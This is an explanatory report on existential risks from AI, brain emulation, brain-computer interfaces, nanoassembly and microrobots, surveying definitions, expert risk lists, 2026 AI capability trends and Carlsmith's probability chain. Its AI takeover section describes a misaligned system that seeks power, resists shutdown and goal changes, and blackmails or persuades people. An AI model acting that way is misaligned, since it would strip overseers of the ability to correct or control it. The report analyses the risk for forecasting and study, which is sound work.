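# Existential Risk from Technologies Expected Within Fifty Years: AI, Brain Emulation, Brain-Computer Interfaces, Nanoassembly and Microrobots

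## What an existential risk is, and what the five technologies are

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For most of history such risks came only from nature, such as from large asteroids. Since 1945 people have created others, beginning with nuclear weapons. Much of the research now concerns technologies that are immature or do not yet exist. Five of these are artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, brain-computer interfaces, general nanoassembly and microrobotics. Each may mature within about fifty years, and people have named each as a possible existential risk.

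### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is the risk of an event that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The definition is based on a grid with two dimensions, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the group would suffer. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them.

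| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

Bostrom's "terminal" category includes permanent harms other than death, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would count as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover.

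The third dimension is probability, which here means the best judgement available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster with the knowledge of the day. Forecasts about machines that no one has built also depend on current knowledge, so the estimated risk may shrink or grow as the engineering becomes clearer.

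Bostrom then sorted existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". Three of the definitions use the word "posthuman", meaning a society of beings who have much greater physical and mental capacities and much longer lives because of technology.

- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that drives intelligent life on Earth to extinction. Someone might, for instance, release self-replicating machines that eat up the biosphere.
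- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never reach the posthuman stage. A world government stable enough to halt technological progress for ever would have this effect.
- A shriek is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One copied mind might enhance itself, take power and arrange everything to suit its own preferences.
- A whimper begins with a posthuman civilization that gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value, as it might if evolutionary competition wore those values away.

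Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the scheme into four new classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization, and subsequent ruination. The paper also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", which means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The revised definition uses the phrase "premature extinction". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds a difficulty with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, because our species will come to an end some day whatever happens. The word "premature" deals with this difficulty.

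Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would include descendants who had changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens*. If intelligent machines outlived the people who built them, humanity in this sense would survive. The definition doesn't settle whether its potential would survive too, because that depends on what one values in intelligent life.

Some scholars object to this dependence on values. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that they find Bostrom's idea of a desirable future heavily influenced by transhumanism, the movement for overcoming human biological limits through technology, and doubt that most people share it. The objection is fair when applied to crunches, since a contented world that had permanently ruled out enhancement might count as an existential disaster. It has little force when applied to extinction,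 a permanent fall to a foraging life or an endless global tyranny, because almost nobody's idea of a good future includes those. Most of the fears about the five technologies concern one of these three outcomes.

### Extinction, catastrophe, lock-in and risk factors

"Global catastrophe" is a looser term. One definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another starts at the death of a tenth of the world's population. Forecasters need a threshold that a judge could check afterwards, so forecasting studies have counted an event as a global catastrophe if more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The studies have counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

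The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors could have descendants throughout that time.

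Parfit's comparison is about value and leaves open whether survivors would rebuild. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan is a useful case. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail. Xia and colleagues, in a study that ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, estimate that more than 2 billion people could die, though a rival team predicts less soot and a milder outcome. Even if 2 billion died, about 6 billion people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 2000, and most of the world's cities, factories and libraries would still be standing. Bostrom used the same war as an example of a disaster that is not existential, because it would not permanently destroy humankind's potential.

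A worse war might bring down civilization everywhere. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even then, and puts the burden of explanation on anyone who predicts that they would not. One possible explanation is that earlier generations have already used up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach. Surviving records of how things once worked would push the other way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures, if one of them spares knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild and the other permanently removes them. The death toll alone is therefore a poor guide. For a disaster that people might or might not recover from, the risk has two parts:

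P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(no recovery, given the disaster)

An estimate of the second part assumes that the disaster has already happened, and a forecaster who gives one has to say so.

Lock-in is a state of the world that those living in it can no longer change. It is existential when that state is drastically worse than what humanity could otherwise have had, even if nobody dies. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, described "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives with no way out. Such a regime could keep eight billion people alive, in which case it would meet neither of the forecasters' thresholds.

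The word "permanent" is difficult to apply. Past tyrannies fell when rulers died, supporters defected or rival states defeated them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that advanced AI might weaken these checks, because a regime could secure lasting loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones, whom it can never be sure of, and because a world government would have no rivals. History contains no example of a regime that nothing could remove, so a forecaster has to decide how strongly these reasons support the claim that one could be permanent.

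An existential risk factor is anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, according to the online reference entry *Existential risk factor*. Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, distinguishes two ways a factor can do this, which match the two parts of the equation. A factor may make a nuclear war more likely to begin, or make a war that has begun more likely to end in extinction or unrecoverable collapse. In the interview with Fitch, Ord gives the example of war between great powers, which formed the background to the invention of the atomic bomb. Something can be both a factor and a direct risk. Climate change, for example, strains international cooperation, and some scholars also fear that in an extreme form it could make the Earth uninhabitable.

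### The five technologies

Artificial intelligence is the only one of the five in mass use. Its mature form is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers worry most about a more capable version, which ÓhÉigeartaigh describes as autonomous and superhuman at thinking and strategic planning. AI systems in 2026 match or beat experts at many well-defined tasks and can work alone for long stretches. They are less reliable on open-ended tasks, and people still direct much of their work.

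Whole-brain emulation would produce a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Engineers would have to scan the brain, work out its connectome (the map of its neurons and their connections), learn how each part responds to the others, and run the resulting model on a computer. Bostrom describes a successful upload as keeping the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. An emulation defined only by its behaviour might or might not be conscious. Researchers have mapped the connectomes of small animals such as a roundworm, with 302 neurons, and a fruit fly, with roughly 140,000. No one has emulated a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons.

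Emulation differs from AI that is only inspired by the brain. An artificial neural network has many simple units with adjustable connections, an idea taken from the brain, but its developers set those connections by training it on data rather than by copying anyone's brain. An emulation would start with a particular person's memories and character, and whoever held the file could copy that person.

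Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, stimulate it, or do both. Rafferty's examples include research prototypes that turn neural activity into speech in real time, and deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease by sending current into the brain through electrodes. The obstacles to wider use were cost, size, the need for surgery and a lack of precision, and in 2026 interfaces remain mainly medical and experimental. A mature interface would be cheap and safe enough for whole populations, and could read intentions and attitudes in detail or change what a person feels. The concern is with these advanced forms. Rafferty thinks it very unlikely that a cochlear implant, which restores hearing, has any bearing on existential risk.

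General nanoassembly, also called molecular or atomically precise manufacturing, would build a wide range of products by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design specifies. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that its mature form would make possible bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. Self-replication, in which a machine makes working copies of itself from available materials, is not necessary for nanoassembly. General nanoassembly is still theoretical. Manufacturers make today's nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes and the fine mineral particles in sunscreen, in bulk by chemical and physical processes, without choosing the position of each atom. Laboratory instruments can move single atoms, but slowly, and nobody can build a general range of products that way.

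A microrobot is a robot between a few micrometres and a few millimetres in size, although some authors also include larger, insect-sized machines. Researchers have built small flying robots and tiny swimming robots that they steer with magnetic fields. Most depend on outside power or control, or run only briefly. Mature microrobots would supply their own power, find their way and act together in large numbers without supervision.

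Nanomachines are smaller than microrobots, usually well under a micrometre, and have working parts on the scale of molecules. How they are built matters as much to the distinction as their size. An engineer can carve a microrobot part from a cube of silicon a tenth of a millimetre wide, using methods like those of chip-making, without controlling the position of any of the cube's 5 × 10¹⁶ or so atoms. Bostrom's bacterium-sized replicators would be close in size to the smallest microrobots, but building them would require nanoassembly, so their dangers belong under that heading.

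### The fifty-year window and the three roles

The window for each technology to arrive in a form that could do existential harm runs from 2026 to about 2076. The harm itself may come later. A regime might acquire the means of permanent control in 2070 but need decades to make its rule secure, and a whimper could take far longer. Forecasters therefore have to state whether they are predicting the technology's arrival or the harm.

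A technology can contribute to a catastrophe as an agent with its own aims, as a tool or weapon that people use, or as a factor that worsens some other risk. AI can play all three roles, and the pathways ÓhÉigeartaigh lists for it match them. People might lose control of an AGI whose aims conflict with theirs. They might use AI to fight more destructive wars. AI might also advance other sciences, including biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results.

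An emulation could also be an agent, since a copied mind would keep the person's motives. Interfaces, nanoassemblers and simple microrobots have no goals, so the danger comes from people misusing them or losing control of them. A replicator that escaped from a laboratory, for example, would spread without any purpose. In Rafferty's account, brain-computer interfaces act mainly as a factor, because they would make a global tyranny easier to maintain. A forecaster needs to find out different things for each role. For an agent, much depends on what it would aim at and whether people could stop it; for a weapon, on who could get it and how well others could defend themselves. The danger from a factor can be no larger than the danger of the catastrophe it contributes to.

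A forecaster judging the five technologies first checks whether each belongs on the list and whether something more dangerous is missing. The longest step is to trace separately how the mature form of each technology could do lasting harm to all of humanity, and to test each link in that chain of events against the evidence and the objections. The forecaster then estimates dates and probabilities, which mean little until it is clear what would have to happen. The next step is to compare the five risks and set out the questions that a proper study of each would have to answer. Because the technologies will not arrive in isolation, the forecaster then asks how each would change the timing and danger of the others. The last step is to say which conclusions the evidence supports and what would settle the remaining questions.

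## Deciding which technologies belong on the list

People have proposed dozens of ways humanity might end, and a forecaster can't study them all closely. A future technology belongs on the list if it passes three tests.

- Severity: its mature form could plausibly kill everyone or cause lock-in.
- Timing: that form could arrive by about 2076.
- Novelty: it would add a danger that existing technology does not.

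"Plausibly" sets a low bar. It means that someone can describe a chain of events from the technology to the disaster in which no step contradicts well-established science, even if the chain is improbable. A low bar makes sense at this stage because listing a harmless technology wastes some months of study, but a forecaster who leaves out a dangerous one may never look at it again.

The novelty test excludes new versions of old dangers. A faster missile for nuclear warheads would fail it, because a nuclear war could destroy as much without one. The test compares each technology with what governments and terrorists can do today, not with other future technologies. Otherwise the other four would be excluded before anyone had studied them, because AI might one day do most of what they could.

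### The lists of Joy and Bostrom

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, wrote one of the best-known early warnings for the magazine *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy chose them through conversation and reading rather than a formal method. In 1998 he had met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots, and had then read books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

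Joy chose these three partly because engineered organisms, nanobots and robots could all copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy's other reason was that small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that earlier weapons of mass destruction required. By "robotics" Joy mainly meant machines as intelligent as people, so the entry corresponds more to AI than to microrobots.

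Self-replication and easy access are good reasons to suspect a technology, but they aren't enough to put it on the list. Measles copies itself and has never threatened the human species. Focusing on these two properties also draws attention away from the dangers that come from governments. A regime that used brain-computer interfaces to control its people wouldn't need them to copy themselves or be easy to get.

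In the 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked the bangs, or sudden disasters, by how likely each seemed to cause extinction. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed in order by nuclear war, someone shutting down a computer simulation that we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people), a genetically engineered disease, and a nanotechnology accident. He based the order on his judgement and offered it mainly as a starting point for discussion.

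Bostrom lists takeover by an upload, his term for an emulated mind, among the risks he calls shrieks. He doesn't list brain-computer interfaces, but he mentions "mind-control technologies" as something that could protect a world government from revolt. He left out supervolcanoes, solar flares and the loss of biodiversity because they seemed too unlikely to destroy humanity, so in effect he applied a stricter severity test.

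### The Oxford survey of 2008

The next list came with numbers from more than one person. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal poll of people attending a conference on such risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
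|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

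Nanotech weapons and AI had the highest median estimates for extinction, at 5% each. Comparing the medians for extinction with those for a billion deaths gives a rough idea of how often respondents expected a disaster that large to leave survivors. For AI both figures are 5%, which suggests that respondents expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. The extinction figure is half the billion-death figure for nanotech weapons, a fifth for engineered pandemics and a tenth for nuclear war. These ratios are only suggestive, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

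Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the true medians were lower. They also warned that optimism, pessimism and other biases could distort the answers. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when it is split into named parts (unpacking bias), and to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic).

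People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most scientists do, and the text of the report doesn't give the number of respondents. The survey is good evidence that this community took nanotechnology as seriously as AI in 2008, but not that the chance of extinction from either was close to 5%.

### The lists of Pamlin and Armstrong, and of Ord

The most systematic list, in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), came from a project for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. It started from a literature review led by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The reviewers found 40 publications that each surveyed at least three global threats. They obtained 22 of these, added ten annual World Economic Forum risk reports as a single source, and recorded which of 34 threats each source mentioned.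 Climate change came up 21 times, nuclear war 18, nanotechnology and genetic engineering 13 each, and AI 11. Among 19 organisations that worked on several global threats, 7 covered nanotechnology and 5 covered AI.

The team then kept only threats that might end civilization or human life and that people could do something about. Experts discussed the selection at two workshops, removed nothing, and added the collapse of the global economic and political system. The final twelve include AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which is the design of new biological parts and organisms. The AI entry covers whole-brain emulation, partly as a hopeful possibility, because Pamlin and Armstrong thought that AIs with properly human minds might avoid many of the problems of other AIs.

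Pamlin and Armstrong excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from space, partly because nobody could do anything about one. Leaving out such risks suits a document written to prompt action, but a forecaster should not do the same, because a danger is no less likely when people can't counter it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave personal estimates of the chance that each of several risks would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put AI that is not aligned with human values at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He did not estimate nanotechnology separately, but included it in a group of "other" human-made risks that he put at 1 in 50 in total. The group also included dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

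In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord returned to four of the risks. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. None of the four estimates had moved far, and he did not discuss nanotechnology. One reassuring change was that the leading AI systems were then language models that did not, by themselves, pursue goals in the world. Ord expected people to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so, which makes this change less reassuring.

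The table shows where each list places the five technologies, with engineered pathogens for comparison. A dash means the technology has no entry of its own.

| List | AI | Emulation | Brain-computer interfaces | Nanoassembly | Microrobots | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Yes, as robotics | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Mind control, as an aid to world government | Yes, twice | – | Yes |
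| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Yes | – | – | Yes, twice | – | Yes |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Yes | Within AI | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ord, 2020 | Yes | – | – | Within "other" | – | Yes |

AI and engineered pathogens are on all five lists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the lists have links to one Oxford research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom directed the institute and helped to arrange its part in the 2015 project, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord worked there. They read one another's work and attended the same workshops, so their lists can't count as four independent opinions.

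### Why nanotechnology faded

Nanotechnology led Bostrom's ranking of the routes to extinction in 2002 and tied with AI in 2008, but Ord's 2020 estimates didn't list it separately. In the online forum post *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, MichaelA (2020) dates the change to around 2010 and finds little public discussion of the reasons. Nanotechnology was still ahead of AI in Pamlin and Armstrong's count, but this is consistent with that date because the count covered books and articles from earlier years.

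This is partly because people came to define the danger more narrowly. The book chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* separates molecular manufacturing, which might threaten the whole world, from the many other nanoscale technologies, most of which do not appear to. Governments and companies invested in new materials, coatings and electronics, so "nanotechnology" became an established industry while molecular manufacturing remained theoretical.

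Doubts about feasibility mattered too. Umbrello and Baum (2018) warn in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that atomically precise manufacturing may not be feasible, although its effects could be dramatic if it is. *Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, an investigation by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found little consensus about whether it could work, how to develop it or when it might arrive. Early advocates had made matters worse by writing for the public before doing much technical work and by dismissing the chemists whose help they needed, many of whom then kept their distance.

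The people the funder interviewed thought that anyone who followed the field closely would be very unlikely to miss a sudden advance towards dangerous capabilities, unless a government ran a secret programme. This was a further reason to wait, since a philanthropist could return to nanotechnology if the field began to advance. But this argument depends on someone continuing to watch the field, and the investigation listed how much warning there would be as an open question.

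AI, meanwhile, was making visible progress and attracting researchers and money. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) did the most to start the worry about nanotechnology, later worked on AI at the Oxford institute. Some of the remaining concern about nanotechnology also shifted to AI. In a 2021 comment on the forum post, MichaelA noted that nanotechnology still came up often in debates about AI, but as a tool that an AI might use against people.

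Most of these reasons make nanoassembly less likely to arrive by 2076 but hardly affect how dangerous it would be if it did. A forecaster should therefore lower the probability of arrival and leave the estimate of severity unchanged. Dropping nanoassembly from the list would be justified only if someone showed that it cannot work or that its mature form would be harmless.

### The five technologies against the tests

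The judgements in this table are provisional, because each depends on a chain of events that needs closer study.

| Technology | Severity | Timing | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Passes: an AI might turn on people, or a regime might use it to rule permanently | Passes: systems already match experts at many tasks | Passes: no existing weapon has aims of its own |
| Whole-brain emulation | Passes: one enhanced copy might take lasting power | Uncertain: scientists have mapped only small brains | Passes: nobody can copy a person today |
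| Brain-computer interfaces | Borderline: lock-in only, and only in the hands of a powerful regime | Uncertain: today's devices are far from the mature form | Passes: present surveillance cannot read intentions directly |
| General nanoassembly | Passes: replicators or mass-produced weapons might kill everyone | Doubtful: it may not be feasible | Passes: no factory can make such a range of weapons so cheaply |
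| Microrobotics | Doubtful: mass murder is easier to picture than extinction | Likely to pass: simple versions already exist | Borderline: armies already have drones, and some states have chemical or biological weapons |

Only AI clearly passes all three tests. Whether emulation and nanoassembly belong on the list depends mainly on when they could be built. If that will take a century or more, they don't belong on a fifty-year list, however dangerous they would be.

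Whether brain-computer interfaces belong on the list depends on what counts as "causing" lock-in. They could not create a tyranny by themselves, so on a strict reading the list should instead include global totalitarianism, with interfaces as one factor among several. But a regime that could use them to detect or prevent disloyalty inside people's heads would no longer need to fear the defections that helped bring down past tyrannies. That is enough reason to include them, though the case is weaker than it is for AI.

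Microrobots have the weakest case for inclusion, and none of the five lists has an entry for them. They stay on this list because the bar is low and nobody has ruled out that large numbers of cheap, self-guided machines could hunt down people on a scale that drones cannot. They would come off if a convincing calculation showed that such swarms could not reach most of the world's population, or could do nothing that existing weapons cannot.

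### Engineered pathogens and mirror-image bacteria

The same tests can show whether the list of five leaves out something more dangerous. Engineered pathogens are the obvious candidate. Pamlin and Armstrong observe that all the features of an extremely devastating disease already exist in nature, but in different diseases: rabies is almost always fatal, the common cold spreads very easily, and HIV has a long incubation period. Someone might deliberately combine these features in one pathogen.

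Researchers have also made a virus deadlier by accident. Bostrom describes an Australian team that was trying to control mice with a contraceptive virus. The team's modified mousepox killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect people, but some suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The team's work soon appeared in the open scientific literature.

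The main doubt about engineered pathogens is whether they are severe enough. A disease would have to reach isolated islands, research stations and people who had shut themselves away, and spread faster than vaccines and quarantines could stop it. Ord notes that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two. But a disease with a long symptomless period could spread widely before anyone knew to hide from it, and an attacker could release several diseases at once. Engineered pathogens therefore pass the severity test, which requires only a plausible chain of events. They also pass on timing, because much of the necessary biology exists, and on novelty, because natural diseases do not evolve to kill as many people as possible.

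Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things mostly use left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror-image bacterium would have all of these reversed. Chemists have made mirror versions of single proteins and strands of DNA, but nobody has made a whole mirror cell.

Immune systems detect many germs by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria also depend on molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape them all. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and might spread through the environment with few natural enemies. They urged others not to create mirror bacteria, and thought that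 doing so would probably not be possible for at least ten years.

Mirror bacteria might not starve, even though most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror version of a bacterium that lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide would need little else. How well mirror bacteria would survive in the wild is uncertain, but they pass all three tests, and more clearly than microrobots do. They might destroy crops and wild plants as well as infect people, so survivors would have trouble finding anywhere safe to live.

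The five technologies therefore cover only part of the risk from new technology, and adding up their probabilities would not give the total. It is reasonable to study biology separately because it has its own experts, laboratories and safety rules. Biology is also a useful benchmark, since a forecaster who gives microrobots a higher chance of causing extinction than engineered pathogens should have very good reasons.

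### Vivid dangers and dangers without advocates

Two errors are common in lists like these. People include dangers because they are vivid, and they leave out dangers that have no advocates.

Bostrom suggested that films and novels make people overestimate disasters that would make a good story. Audiences have seen many heroes defeat robot armies but very few films in which humanity suddenly dies out, so a robot invasion may feel more realistic. The best-known nanotechnology disaster is "grey goo", in which runaway replicators eat the living world. Yet Bostrom ranked this kind of accident five places below deliberate misuse, and the median respondent to a 2008 survey thought extinction by nanotech accident was a tenth as likely as extinction by nanotech weapons.

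Fiction can also have the opposite effect, making a real danger seem childish because the plot is familiar. Joy recalled that robotic villains were common in science fiction, and wondered why such stories had not made him worry earlier. Forecasters therefore should not remove a technology from the list because it resembles something in a film, either. They have to examine the chain of events separately from the story.

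Omissions are harder to notice. The 34 threats that Pamlin and Armstrong counted include interstellar clouds, people refusing to have children, and the shutdown of a simulated universe, but none of the headings is for emulation, brain-computer interfaces or microrobots. The likely reason is that a count of publications measures how many people have written about a danger. A philosopher with an interesting argument can put a remote possibility into the literature while nobody writes about a duller, more likely one. Asking experts for ideas doesn't fully solve this. The respondents in 2008 could add their own risks, and those that Sandberg and Bostrom reported ranged from totalitarian world government to contamination from space probes, but did not include any of these three technologies or mirror bacteria.

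One remedy is to search for technologies with particular properties and then apply the tests to them. A forecaster can ask which emerging technologies would copy themselves, which a small group could use, which would evade every known defence, and which would let rulers control what people think. Mirror bacteria have the first and third properties, and forecasters searching this way could have identified them long before 2024.

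Another remedy is to add an entry for dangers nobody has thought of. Pamlin and Armstrong gave unknown risks a 0.1% chance, over a hundred years, of ending human life or permanently wrecking civilization. In his book, Ord put unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics and more than thirty times the earlier figure. The estimates are so far apart that neither is much more than a guess, but leaving the entry out in effect sets the risk at zero.

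## Artificial intelligence: how it could end or cripple humanity, and the evidence so far

AI is already widely used, so forecasters can study real systems as well as imagined ones. It could cause an existential catastrophe in four main ways: takeover by misaligned systems, misuse by people, seizure of power by a small group, and a gradual loss of human influence. All four depend on AI becoming more capable than it is now.

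### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes on half its attempts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures it mainly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

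AI has also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit.

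Computers can often check answers in software and mathematics, so developers can train models in these fields with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and an automatic grader rewards the good ones. Models do worse where success is harder to define. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

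The time horizon is also easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

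AI's effect on AI research matters most for the risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

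If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement might speed up the next, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks this loop into stages: better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. The loop could still slow down, because researchers also need computer chips for their experiments, and extra labour can't replace those indefinitely. After the METR assessment, Davidson expected AI to automate AI research much sooner than before, but became only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Forecasters should treat when automation happens and whether an explosion follows as separate questions, because the speed of the final stage determines how long people would have to notice and correct failures.

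### Takeover by misaligned systems

Researchers have written more about takeover than about the other three routes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning, which is roughly as follows.

1. Developers can't specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
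2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because all three help it to succeed. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. AI becomes far more capable than people, perhaps through an intelligence explosion.
4. People notice that a system is not doing what they intended and try to shut it down or change its goal, and it resists.
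5. The system is better than they are at planning and persuasion, so it wins.

This argument does not require an AI to hate anyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares a misaligned AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people containing it, as a misaligned AI might.

Software could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to do things for it. Copies of a system could coordinate more closely than any human organisation, influence politics, or develop new weapons and manufacturing methods, possibly including nanotechnology. Carlsmith adds that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

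Many writers support the argument with an analogy. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

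Some critics doubt that a very intelligent system would have harmful goals. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without acting on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and learning what people mean by "good" would not make it start trying to win. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee good values, but training on human writing and human feedback might usually produce them.

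### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith broke the argument that AI could take over into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Carlsmith's figures.

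| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
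| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

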